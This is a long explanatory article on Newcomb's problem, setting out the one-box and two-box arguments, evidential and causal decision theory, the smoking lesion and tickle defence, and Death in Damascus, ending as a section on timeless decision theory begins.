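# Newcomb's problem, rival decision theories, and what is replaced when an agent weighs a choice

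## The two boxes and the two arguments

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. A player faces two boxes. The clear box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing), and keeps whatever is inside. Before the game, a predictor with an excellent record has forecast the player's choice. The opaque box holds the million if the predictor expected one-boxing and is empty if the predictor expected two-boxing.

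| | Predictor expected one-boxing, opaque box holds $1,000,000 | Predictor expected two-boxing, opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, devised the problem in 1960. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it at a cocktail party through David Kruskal, a mutual friend at Princeton. Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and in "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice" (1969), which started a debate among philosophers. Martin Gardner brought the problem to a much wider public in July 1973 through his *Scientific American* column on mathematical games. Readers sent so many letters that Gardner gave Nozick the March 1974 column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*,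 to answer them. Schmidtz and Wright note in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) that Nozick returned to the problem in a 1993 book.

### The conditions

The problem is easy to spoil by filling in a detail the wrong way. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) lists the problem's conditions, including several that earlier writers seldom stated.

The predictor fills the boxes before the player begins to deliberate, and the player then has ample time to think. If the player deliberated before the forecast, the deliberation could influence it, and the player would have an ordinary causal reason to settle on one box. Some of Gardner's readers saw this. They would do their best to decide on one box if the predictor was still gathering data, and a few hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both. Nozick commented that they gave the predictor too little credit.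 If the forecast came before they had ever heard of the problem, the same readers would take both boxes.

Neal's predictor is part of the physical world and makes its prediction by examining the player, perhaps with some knowledge of the player's history. It cannot look into the future. If it could, the choice would cause the contents of the box, and there would be no dispute about what to choose.

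The player knows the rules, the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, but not the forecast. Neal adds that nothing else the player knows should change the probability that the forecast is right, given the choice. A player may have a headache, or may have hated a course on decision theory, but if such facts made the predictor less reliable for this player, the advertised accuracy would be the wrong number to use. The player also cares only about the money from this single round, and values it in proportion to the dollars. Proportional value is assumed for convenience, since one could adjust the sums for a player to whom the second half-million matters less than the first. Nozick also specified that the opaque box stays empty if the predictor expects the player to choose by a coin toss or some other random event.

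The predictor's accuracy, written r and set here at 0.99, has to hold for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. A high overall success rate does not guarantee that. Suppose 1,000 people play and 990 of them take both boxes. A predictor who always forecasts "two boxes" without looking at anyone is right 99% of the time but never fills an opaque box. The ten one-boxers get nothing, and the players have no reason to take only the opaque box. The philosopher Isaac Levi read "highly accurate" in this overall sense in 1975 and concluded that the problem has no determinate solution. Neal replies that the phrase naturally refers to the predictor's skill, so one should require the same r for both groups.

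### The argument from expected payoff

A utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The player here values money in proportion to its amount, so expected utility is equivalent to expected payoff in dollars.

The argument for one-boxing weights the outcomes by conditional probabilities. The probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability that A and B are both true divided by the probability that B is true. Suppose again that there are 1,000 players, but now 500 are one-boxers and 500 are two-boxers, and the predictor gets 99% of each group right. Then 495 one-boxers and 5 two-boxers find the million. The probability that a randomly chosen player's opaque box is full is therefore 500 out of 1,000, or 0.5. It is 495 out of 500,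 or 0.99, given that the player one-boxes, and 5 out of 500, or 0.01, given that the player two-boxes.

The argument then goes:

1. Given that the player takes only the opaque box, the probability that it holds $1,000,000 is 0.99.
2. Given that the player takes both boxes, the probability that the opaque box holds $1,000,000 is 0.01.
3. The expected payoff of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability given that the player takes that option.
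4. So one-boxing has an expected payoff of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
5. And two-boxing has an expected payoff of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.
6. The player should choose the option with the higher expected payoff.
7. Therefore the player should take only the opaque box.

The conclusion does not require a near-perfect predictor. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calculates the expected payoffs at 95% accuracy, in pounds, and gets £950,000 for one-boxing and £51,000 for two-boxing. Let a be the predictor's accuracy with one-boxers and b the accuracy with two-boxers. One-boxing then has an expected payoff of a × $1,000,000, while two-boxing has $1,000 plus (1 − b) × $1,000,000, so one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever a + b is greater than 1.001. A predictor who always forecasts "two boxes" has a = 0 and b = 1, which falls just short.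 If the two accuracies are equal, each has to exceed 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. Many of Gardner's correspondents worked out that cutoff for themselves and thought it settled the problem.

### The argument from dominance

One option dominates another if it does better in every state, where a state is a way things might be for all the player knows. The second argument needs no probabilities at all:

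1. The opaque box already holds $1,000,000 or already holds nothing, and the player's choice has no causal influence on which.
2. If it holds $1,000,000, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking only the opaque box pays $1,000,000.
3. If it holds nothing, taking both boxes pays $1,000 and taking only the opaque box pays $0.
4. If one option does better than another in every state, and the choice has no causal influence on which state obtains, the player should choose the option that does better.
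5. Therefore the player should take both boxes.

Premise 4 needs its causal clause, which Yudkowsky (2010) includes when he states the principle in *Timeless Decision Theory*. Without it, the principle would justify bad choices. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student who notices that she will have more fun not studying, whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it. She would be wrong to skip studying for that reason, because studying affects whether she passes. In Newcomb's problem, the player's choice does not affect what is in the box.

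Several writers have tried to make premise 1 vivid by imagining that someone else can see inside the opaque box. Yudkowsky suggests that the box has no back, so a friend standing behind it can see whether it holds a million dollars or nothing while the player is still deciding. In the textbook's version, the friend has also agreed to signal secretly which choice would be better. She will signal "take both" whether the box is full or empty. The player therefore knows her advice without looking at her, and on this view should follow it even if she does not exist.

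A one-boxer can reply that perhaps dominance applies only where the states are probabilistically independent of the options, meaning that choosing an option doesn't change the probability of any state. Nozick considered this reply in his original essay. In Newcomb's problem the states are not independent of the choice, since the probability that the box is full is 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing. The dominance argument also depends suspiciously heavily on how the states are described. If the states are instead "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong", they are independent of the choice, since r is the same either way. But then neither option dominates, because one-boxing pays more if the forecast is right and two-boxing pays more if it is wrong. A defender of dominance therefore has to say why the contents of the box are the proper states to use.

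Nozick's answer, which he repeated in Gardner's column, was a case about a man who does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a dominant gene for a fatal disease that strikes in one's middle thirties, and the other did not. The gene also gives its bearers a scholarly temperament. The man would somewhat prefer an academic life to a career in professional baseball, but becoming an academic would be strong evidence that he has the gene. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that the man should therefore play baseball to make an early death less likely. The man's choice of career is evidence about who his father is, but has no effect on who his father is. Nozick concluded that a correlation between choice and state is not enough to set dominance aside, because what matters is whether the choice influences the state. He thought that dominance also applies to Newcomb's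 problem, though that case is less clear.

He did not think the parallel settled the matter by itself. He wrote that anyone who uses an easy case to force a verdict in a hard one must also explain why the hard case seems harder, and that the explanation must not give any reason to treat the two differently. That is a fair demand, and a one-boxer could press it by pointing to a difference between the cases. The gene does not depend on how the man reasons about baseball, whereas the forecast is about how the player will handle this very choice, so it is connected to the choice through the player's deliberation. The later theories disagree in large part about whether that difference matters.

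### How people divide

Nozick reported in 1969 that almost everyone finds the answer perfectly obvious, but that people split about evenly over what it is. Of the first 148 letters to Gardner, 89 were for one box, 37 for both, 5 for some form of cheating, and 17 were from readers who thought the set-up or the predictor impossible. Professional philosophers lean towards two boxes. In the 2020 survey run by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, 39.03% of the 1,071 people who answered the question accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.19% towards one, and 30.81% gave some other answer, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. (The total exceeds 100% because respondents could endorse more than one answer.) Another 714 respondents skipped the question or said they did not know the problem well enough, so two-boxers were only about 23% of everyone who took the survey.

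William Riker, a political scientist, suggested in a letter to Gardner that the two camps might just want money to different degrees. One would measure such a difference by people's choices among ordinary gambles. Nozick pointed out that people on opposite sides need not differ in those choices at all, so the disagreement has to be about something else.

### Observing a choice and setting it

A causal graph gives a way to say what. It is a diagram with a variable at each point and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. For Newcomb's problem a simple version has two chains:

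```
player's earlier state -> forecast -> opaque box -> payoff
player's earlier state -> act -> payoff
```

The player's earlier state (brain, character, habits of thought) is a cause of both the forecast and the act, which is why the two match so often. The act itself has no effect on what is in the opaque box.

Someone who observes the act can reason up the second chain and down the first. Seeing the player one-box is evidence about the earlier state, and therefore about the forecast and the box, which is why P(full | one-box) is 0.99. An intervention, written do(A = a), instead sets the variable A to the value a and cuts the arrows that normally lead into A, leaving the rest of the graph alone. Once the act no longer depends on the earlier state, it carries no information about the forecast, so P(full | do(act = one-box)) and P(full | do(act = two-box)) both equal P(full), which is 0.5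 among the 1,000 players with 500 of each kind.

The act is evidence in premise 3 of the first argument and is not a cause in premise 1 of the second. Both premises correctly describe the same graph. William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to Gardner in favour of taking both boxes, objected that the first argument compares the average winnings of people who choose one box with those of people who choose two, when the player needs to know what each choice would pay one given individual. A one-boxer can answer that the player is one of those people, and that the averages are the best guide to how an individual will do.

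### Source code, function and policy

The graph treats the choice as a single event, but a player arrives at it by some process, and the predictor presumably forecasts the choice by learning something about that process. If the player is a program, three things that ordinary speech runs together come apart. Here is one such program, offered as an illustration and not as advice:

```
def choose(r, seen):
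    if seen == "million": return "both"
    return "opaque only" if r > 0.5005 else "both"
```

The source code is the text of these three lines. Renaming r to accuracy throughout changes the source code but not the program's answers. The function is the relation between inputs and outputs, which assigns an act to every combination of accuracy and observation. Changing 0.5005 to 0.6 changes the function, because the two versions return different acts when r is 0.55.

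A policy assigns an act to every observation the player might make. In a game where r is 0.99, this program's policy is to take both boxes if it sees a million in the opaque box and to take only the opaque box otherwise. The version with 0.6 has the same policy in that game, even though it computes a different function. In the standard problem, the player never sees into the opaque box, so there is only one possible observation, and picking a policy amounts to picking an act. In a variant where the player can see the contents first, a policy also covers what the player would have done on seeing different contents.

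### What else changes

Suppose a player is about to take both boxes and is therefore nearly certain that the opaque one is empty. The player wonders what would happen if they took only the opaque box. If the contents stay the same in this supposition, the player would probably get nothing, but if the forecast changes along with the choice, the player would probably get a million dollars. If the predictor made the forecast by running the player's own program, then supposing that the program returns "opaque only" might mean supposing it for this run alone, or for the predictor's run as well.

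Newcomb proposed a variant that makes the question harder to dismiss. The predictor writes down an integer and leaves it in the opaque box, and the player gets the million only if the integer is prime. A believer in backward causation, Nozick observed, can say that the choice affects which number the predictor wrote, but nobody would say that it affects whether a given number is prime. Any sensible supposition must therefore keep some things fixed, while others may change with the choice. Each decision theory has to specify what else an agent should suppose is different when they suppose that they choose otherwise.

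## Evidential and causal decision theory: conditioning on the act or changing only the act

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT), the two standard answers, can each be treated as a procedure that takes an agent from a world model to an act. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give the general form in *Functional Decision Theory*. The agent starts with a world model, its representation of how things are and what depends on what. For each available act, it makes a copy of the model, altered so that it performs that act. It then works out the expected utility in each copy and performs the act whose copy scores highest.

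EDT and CDT share all of this. They differ over what the world model has to contain and over the replacement, the change that turns the model into the altered copy. The philosopher James Joyce, who defends CDT, made much the same point in 1999. He wrote that the two sides agree on how to value prospects but disagree about the perspective from which an agent should judge its own acts.

### Conditioning on the act

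An EDT agent's world model is a probability distribution over the ways things might be. To evaluate an act, the agent conditions on it. That means discarding every possibility in which it does something else, and scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to 1. The expected utility of an act a is then

```
EDT:  EU(a) = sum over outcomes o of  P(o | a) × U(o)
```

where U(o) is the utility of outcome o. If the agent has observed something, it conditions on the observation too.

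The 1,000 players from the earlier example, 500 of each kind, show how this works:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxes | 495 | 5 |
| Two-boxes | 5 | 495 |

A player who considers herself a random member of this population evaluates one-boxing by crossing out the bottom row. Of the 500 players left, 495 have a full box, which gives the earlier figure of $990,000. To evaluate two-boxing she crosses out the top row instead, and gets $11,000. She one-boxes. The proportion of one-boxers in the population makes no difference, because she only ever looks along one row at a time. (She does need some players in each row, since she can't condition on an act that has probability zero.)

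An EDT player one-boxes whenever the predictor's accuracy r is above 0.5005, the cutoff worked out earlier, at which both options are worth $500,500. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) gives the general condition. If the clear box holds x and the opaque box may hold a prize z, EDT favours one-boxing when a forecast of two-boxing is more probable given two-boxing than given one-boxing, by a margin greater than x/z. On the standard numbers, x/z is 0.001 and the margin is r − (1 − r), or 2r − 1, which gives the same cutoff. The cutoff is low only because the clear box holds so little compared with the prize. If the clear box held $500,000, r would have to exceed 0.75.

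EDT's defenders like it for reasons unrelated to Newcomb's problem. It needs only probabilities and utilities, not causation, a notion that Bertrand Russell wanted to remove from philosophy. The chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives another reason. Under Richard Jeffrey's theory of utility in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the expected utility of an act, calculated as above, equals the utility of the proposition that one performs it. An EDT agent therefore performs whichever act it would be most pleased to learn that it was going to perform. A defender of CDT has to say that a rational agent sometimes chooses a less desirable act over a more desirable one, which sounds odd.

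EDT also has odd results, such as leading a player to pay to avoid free information, as the philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1982. Suppose the predictor threatens to show the player what is in the opaque box unless she pays $100,000. Once she has seen the contents, her choice gives her no further evidence about them, so she would take both boxes whatever she saw. If the predictor foresaw that with the usual accuracy, she can expect about $11,000 from looking. If she pays and then takes only the opaque box without looking, she can expect $890,000. An EDT player therefore pays, and on these numbers she would pay anything up to $979,000 to avoid looking.

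### Changing only the act

Defenders of CDT object to evaluating acts by conditional probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the objection with a choice between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. Given that a rational agent picked up the $1, she probably had a good reason. Maybe a strange man nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But an agent who wants to know what would happen if she picked up the $1 should conclude only that she would be poorer than if she picked up the $100.

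*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes two ways of supposing something, using an example from the Second World War. If we suppose that Germany did have nuclear weapons in 1944, we conclude that something must have stopped Hitler from using them, perhaps sabotage, because we know he never did. If we ask instead what would have happened if Germany had built such weapons in 1944, the answer is that he would probably have used them and might have won the war. The first kind of supposition, which philosophers call indicative, adds a proposition to our beliefs and adjusts the rest to fit. The second, called subjunctive, keeps the world as it was up to the relevant time, changes just enough to let the supposed event happen, and lets things run on from there under the usual laws. EDT agents suppose their acts indicatively, while CDT agents suppose them subjunctively.

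Robert Stalnaker proposed using subjunctive conditionals for this purpose in a 1972 letter to the philosopher David Lewis. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, developed the idea and made it public. Write a □→ o for "if I were to do a, then o would happen". Their formula is

```
CDT (Gibbard and Harper):  EU(a) = sum over o of  P(a □→ o) × U(o)
```

Causal decision theory uses the probability of a conditional sentence where EDT uses a conditional probability. The player's choice has no effect on the forecast, so the probability that the opaque box would be full if she were to one-box equals the probability that it is full. The same goes for two-boxing.

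In ordinary English, a conditional can reason backwards from a supposed event to an earlier one. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man who insists on eight hours' sleep and got up at 8am today. "If I had got up at 6am, I would have gone to bed at 10pm" could easily be true of him. On this reading, "if I were to one-box, the predictor would have foreseen it" is also true, and the formula would favour one-boxing. The paper allows, however, that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate that their conditional rules out backtracking.

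Lewis's own version, in *Causal decision theory* (1981), avoids a different problem with Gibbard and Harper's formula. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, explains the problem with a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Suppose there is no fact about how the coin would land if you took the bet. Then "if I took the bet, I would lose $99" and "if I took the bet, I would lose $100" are both false. Both get probability zero, so the formula values the bet at zero and wrongly permits it.

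Lewis instead assigns probabilities to dependency hypotheses. Each of these is a complete account of which of the things that matter to the agent its present acts would influence, and how. One such hypothesis is that taking the bet would give heads a 50% chance, which leaves open which side would come up. The formula is

```
CDT (Lewis):  EU(a) = sum over hypotheses K of  P(K) × V(a and K)
```

where V(a and K) is the value of doing a if K is true. In Newcomb's problem there are two hypotheses that matter, one for a full box and one for an empty box, and they correspond to the two columns of the original payoff table. The weight P(K) stays the same whichever act the agent is evaluating, and this is how Lewis keeps the act's value as evidence out of the sum.

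A third version uses the interventions from the earlier causal graph. The agent's world model is now a probability distribution together with a graph of what causes what, and the formula is

```
CDT (interventions):  EU(a) = sum over o of  P(o | do(act = a)) × U(o)
```

All three formulas give the same numbers for Newcomb's problem, but the differences between these versions matter for agents who face coin tosses or peculiar conditionals. Gallow shows that Lewis's formula gives the same values as Gibbard and Harper's when it is always determinate which outcome each act would have and outcomes settle everything the agent cares about. A dependency hypothesis is then a list of conditionals, one for each act. The interventionist version also uses conditionals, which by stipulation hold fixed whatever the choice does not causally influence. Lewis thought that causal theorists disagreed mostly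 over emphasis. Rabinowicz, in *Letters from Long Ago*, recalls finding this view too ecumenical, and Brad Armendt also considered the differences philosophically significant.

Let p be the probability that the opaque box is full. According to CDT, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which simplifies to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing comes out exactly $1,000 ahead whatever p is:

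| Probability p that the opaque box is full | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |

In the population of 1,000 players, p is 0.5. A CDT player keeps all 1,000 rows, with the boxes as they are, and imagines every player taking one box, then every player taking two. Howard Sobel and Joyce formulated CDT in roughly this way, with a rule that moves each possible world's probability to worlds in which the agent performs the act being considered.

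A CDT player who knows how she reasons will expect the predictor to have foreseen that she would two-box, so for her p is about 0.01. She then values two-boxing at $11,000, as an EDT player does. They disagree only about one-boxing, which the CDT player values at $10,000 and the EDT player at $990,000.

### The act node as a constant function

Nate Soares, in *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, writes the interventionist version as an algorithm. His causal graph contains a node for the act, and inside that node is a program that implements the agent. The steps are:

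1. Identify the act node A, the available acts and the payoff node U.
2. For each act a, replace the value of A with a function that ignores its input and returns a.
3. Calculate the expected value of U given that A = a.
4. Perform the act with the highest expected value.

His example is a fortune teller who can reliably read people's destinies from their palms. An agent with even odds of a good or bad destiny can pay $10 for surgery that guarantees a lucky palm. A good destiny is worth $100 and a bad one $10. The agent evaluates buying the surgery by replacing its act node with a function that always returns "yes", which gives $90 or $0, an average of $45. A function that always returns "no" gives $100 or $10, an average of $55. The agent therefore declines the surgery, though someone who noticed only that people with lucky palms do well might have paid for it.

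The agent's real program takes in information and deliberates, so its output is evidence about its input and about what sort of program it is. Replacing it with a constant function, which ignores its input, removes that evidence. Soares can therefore write "given that A = a" in the third step without bringing back the correlations that EDT relies on. Once the agent has replaced the node's contents, conditioning on the act and intervening on it give the same result.

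For the program given earlier as an illustration, the replacement used to evaluate one-boxing would be

```
def choose(r, seen):
    return "opaque only"
```

The predictor examined the original three-line program, not this one, and the algorithm has no step in which the agent changes the node that represents the forecast. So the agent imagines itself as a constant function facing a box that the predictor filled based on a more complicated program.

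### The smoking lesion

Skyrms described a case in 1980 that seems to count against EDT, even for a reader who favours one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. She must decide whether to smoke, and she can't observe whether she has the lesion.

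In the simplest version of the case, everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. An EDT agent then calculates:

- Refraining is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- Smoking is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the lesion in place of the player's earlier state and cancer in place of the empty box. The EDT agent refrains from smoking. A CDT agent lets p be the probability that she escapes cancer. She values refraining at p × $1,000,000 and smoking at $1,000 more, so she smokes.

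This time the CDT agent looks like the sensible one. Refraining can't remove the lesion or make the cancer less likely. An agent who refrains only avoids some evidence that she is ill and gives up a pleasure worth $1,000.

EDT can go wrong even when the correlation is less extreme. According to *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, tobacco companies in the 1950s promoted the idea that a gene caused both smoking and cancer, because they assumed that people who believed it would go on smoking. In the chapter's example, a believer assigns smoking a utility of 1 and cancer a utility of −10, and her probability of cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she does not. Under EDT, smoking has a value of −7 and abstaining has a value of −2. Abstaining comes out ahead because the earlier margin condition is met, since the gap of 0.6 between the two probabilities is greater than 1/10,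 the ratio of what she gains by smoking to what she would lose by cancer. An EDT agent would therefore give up cigarettes whether smoking caused cancer or was only a sign of it.

EDT's recommendation seems reasonable in some cases with this structure. The same chapter describes a supporter of candidate A who is deciding whether to vote. A's victory would be worth 200 units of utility to her, and voting would use up 1. Her vote has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the election, so its expected effect on the result is worth only about 0.02 units, and a CDT agent stays at home. But she also thinks that 1–2% of A's supporters will reach the same decision as she does for the same reasons. Her voting would be evidence that all of them vote, so an EDT agent probably votes. Many people who think it foolish to give up smoking in the lesion case would not think it foolish to vote in this one.

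Gibbard and Harper argued that an agent should treat Newcomb's problem and the smoking problem alike, because in both, something outside her influence has already settled whether she gets the large prize when she decides whether to take a small one. On their view, she must either smoke and two-box or refrain and one-box. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, since their theory recommends smoking and one-boxing. Defenders of EDT have an older reply to the argument.

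### The tickle defence

The lesion makes people smoke by making them want to. An agent who is deciding whether to smoke can presumably tell whether she wants to, and this desire, or "tickle", has already given her whatever bad news there is. Suppose 1,000 people divide like this:

| | Lesion, smokes | Lesion, refrains | No lesion, smokes | No lesion, refrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craves cigarettes | 360 | 90 | 40 | 10 |
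| No craving | 5 | 45 | 45 | 405 |

In the whole population, 365 of the 450 smokers have the lesion, against 135 of the 550 abstainers. An EDT agent who knew nothing about her own cravings would therefore value smoking at about $196,000 and refraining at about $749,000. If she notices a craving, however, only the top row applies to her. In that row, 360 of the 400 smokers and 90 of the 100 abstainers have the lesion, which is 90% of each group. Her chance of escaping cancer is therefore 0.108 whether or not she smokes. Refraining is worth $108,000 and smoking $109,000, so she smokes.

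Once the agent knows about the craving, the act carries no further information about the lesion. Statisticians say that the craving screens off the lesion from the act. The philosopher Ellery Eells built a general defence of EDT on this idea in the early 1980s. According to *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023), Eells thought that a naive EDT agent mistakes a common cause of the act and the state for a dependence of the state on the act. He held that a common cause can affect what an agent does only through her beliefs and desires. Even when she has no distinct craving to notice, her knowledge of those beliefs and desires, called a "metatickle", can screen off the common cause from the act.

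If Eells is right, an EDT agent also two-boxes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, he argues that a rational player's beliefs and desires cause both her choice and the forecast. Given those beliefs and desires, the forecast has the same probability whether she takes one box or two. The difference her choice makes to the probability of a one-box forecast therefore falls from 0.98 to zero. EDT favours one-boxing only if that difference exceeds 0.001, so two-boxing now has the higher expected payoff, by $1,000. Eells welcomed this result because he wanted EDT to give CDT's recommendations without referring to causes.

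A defender of EDT who prefers to one-box does not have to follow him that far. One of Neal's conditions for Newcomb's problem is that, given the choice, nothing else the player knows changes the probability that the forecast is right. If the player's self-knowledge screened off the forecast from her choice, the predictor's accuracies with one-boxers and with two-boxers like her would add up to exactly 1, so they could not both be 0.99. The tickle defence therefore works only if the predictor detects nothing beyond what the player can find out by introspection, which an accuracy of 0.99 in both cases rules out. An EDT agent can consistently smoke because she can feel the craving, and one-box because the predictor knows something about her that she doesn't.

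The screening-off would be incomplete if the lesion also influenced smoking through the agent's decision theory, a possibility Neal mentions. If the lesion turned people into causal decision theorists, then reasoning like one would be a bad sign, whatever the agent craved. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who has defended EDT at length, dismisses this possibility in a 2014 book. He argues that a lesion that causes smoking does so among all sorts of people, including those who have never heard of the lesion. EDT and CDT don't disagree about what these people should do, so a tendency to follow one theory or the other would not explain why they smoke. Ahmed therefore finds it absurd to suppose that the lesion works through a decision rule, which leaves desires and beliefs as the only route. That seems right about any lesion one might actually find, though a philosopher could still stipulate a stranger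 one.

Neal also thinks it is more useful to say that a person who can sense the tickle is not in a real smoking lesion case. On this view, the defence shows that the example is a poor test, but does not settle what an EDT agent should do in a good one.

The causalist can answer that the defence wrongly makes the right choice depend on how well the agent introspects. The reason to smoke is that smoking does no harm in the imaginary world, and this is equally true for an agent who is poor at introspection. Yudkowsky and Soares model such an agent. In their version, the lesion determines which of two utility functions she has, and she can't tell which one she is using. Eells objected that it's unrealistic for an agent to choose without knowing her own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and add on EDT's behalf that nobody would smoke in a population of EDT agents. Smoking and the lesion would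 then not be correlated, and the distribution that the problem gives the agent would be false. They recommend that philosophers abandon the smoking lesion.

Their replacement, which Soares and Benja Fallenstein devised in 2015, is a harder case for EDT. An agent hears a rumour that termites have infested her house, which would cost her $1,000,000. She then receives a letter from a predictor who knows whether the rumour is true and is never wrong. The predictor sends the letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay $1,000 on receiving it, or there are termites and she will not pay. Once she has the letter, the probability of termites is 0 given that she pays and 1 given that she refuses. An EDT agent compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000 and pays, although paying does nothing about termites. A CDT agent holds the probability of termites fixed and keeps her $1,000.

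Perfect self-knowledge doesn't help the EDT agent here. The correlation between paying and having no termites comes from the predictor's rule about when to send letters, so it remains even after she has taken all her beliefs and desires into account. Eells's defence doesn't apply, because it covers only cases in which the act and the state have a common cause that the agent can find in herself.

### Impossible interventions

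Yudkowsky and Soares have an equally serious complaint about CDT. A CDT agent facing a perfect predictor takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. If asked what would have happened had she taken only the opaque box, she holds everything fixed except her act and its effects, so she answers that she would have left with nothing, and is glad she took both. But in the situation she describes, the perfect predictor has made a mistake. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a CDT agent always imagines the predictor failing exactly when she makes her own choice, because the intervention disconnects her act from anything in the environment that models or carries out the same decision procedure.

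Soares's post contains a variant with no predictor. Each of two players holds a token worth $100 to its holder and $200 to the other player, and each must decide alone whether to give it away. Let p be the probability that the other player gives. Giving is worth 200p dollars and keeping is worth 300p + 100(1 − p) dollars, which is $100 more, so a CDT agent keeps its token. Suppose the other player is an exact copy of the agent, running the same deterministic program. The copies will do the same thing, so they will get either $200 each or $100 each. The CDT calculation is unchanged and still includes the impossible case in which an agent gets $300 by keeping its token while its copy gives one away, so both copies keep their tokens and get $100 each.

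One causalist reply is that supposing something is different from believing it. The CDT player is as confident as anyone that the predictor was right about her, and she would bet accordingly. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves compare an agent's altered copies of its world model to notes on scratch paper, which the agent uses to evaluate acts and not to make claims about the world. So the agent makes no factual error by using a copy in which the predictor is wrong.

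Supposing an act that the player will not perform also requires her to give up some other assumption. If she is going to two-box and the predictor is perfect, then the box is empty. To suppose that she one-boxes, she has to give up either the assumption that the box is empty or the assumption that the predictor is always right. Gibbard and Harper keep the assumption that the box is empty. As *Two-boxing is irrational* explains, they accept that "if I were to do this, the predictor would have predicted it" is false of whichever act the player does not perform, even when the predictor is infallible.

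Causalists hold the contents of the box fixed when comparing acts because, they say, deliberation is about what is still open. By the time the player chooses, she controls only whether she also gets the $1,000. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* supports this by arguing that agents resort to expected utility when they don't know which act is best in light of all the facts. The player in Newcomb's problem does know, because two-boxing is best whether the box is full or empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a perfect predictor does not change this. A player who one-boxes is then certain to get $1,000,000, but would still have done better by taking both boxes.

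Yudkowsky and Soares answer that "would have done better" already assumes CDT's way of supposing. Each way of altering the world model has its own notion of dominance. If one compares acts by conditioning on them, refraining "dominates" smoking in the lesion problem, which would not impress any causalist. They are right that dominance gives CDT no independent support. But their own charge of impossibility similarly lacks independent support, because they assume that a good supposition must preserve the predictor's accuracy, which the causalist denies.

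They do have an example that doesn't depend on which suppositions one finds natural, adapted from a story that Gibbard and Harper used. Death has perfectly predicted whether an agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will be waiting there. She is now in Damascus. Fleeing to Aleppo would cost her $1,000, and survival is worth $1,000,000 to her. Let q be her probability that Death will be in Damascus. As a CDT agent, she values staying at (1 − q) × $1,000,000 and fleeing at q × $1,000,000 − $1,000. The more she expects to be in either city, the better the other one looks. Under a procedure that Joyce proposed in 2012, she ends up with q at 0.5005, where each option seems to be worth $499,500.

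Now someone offers her, for $1, a truly random coin that even Death can't predict. If she lets the coin decide, she has a 50% chance of surviving. She knows that if she chooses without it, Death will be wherever she goes. But her calculation already gives her about the same chance without the coin, so she refuses to spend the dollar, and dies. A causalist can't dismiss this as a dispute about intermediate steps in a calculation, because those steps led her to turn down a 50% chance of survival that cost only a dollar.

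Holding the past fixed is also awkward in a deterministic world. If the past and the laws of nature together determine what an agent does, then supposing that she does something else means supposing a different past or different laws. Ahmed published a counterexample to CDT in 2013. According to the paper's abstract on PhilArchive, CDT can avoid the counterexample only through a modification that entails incompatibilism, the view that determinism rules out free choice. A causalist could accept incompatibilism, but it is a large commitment to make in order to defend taking both boxes.

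A player who is a deterministic program faces the same difficulty on a small scale. The program returns only one answer on given inputs, so supposing that it returns another requires breaking a link somewhere, and CDT breaks the link between the program and the act. One reader of Soares's post suggested crossing out the impossible outcomes before calculating, so that a player who two-boxes against a perfect predictor would never include $1,001,000 among her payoffs. Another replied that only one outcome happens in a deterministic world. An agent that crossed out all the others would have nothing left to compare, so it needs a rule about which impossible outcomes to keep.

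## Timeless and functional decision theory: changing the output of a computation

Under timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent comparing her options considers only the outcomes in which every process that carries out the same computation gives the same answer. Yudkowsky imposes this restriction by making two additions to the causal graph.

### A node for the result of a calculation

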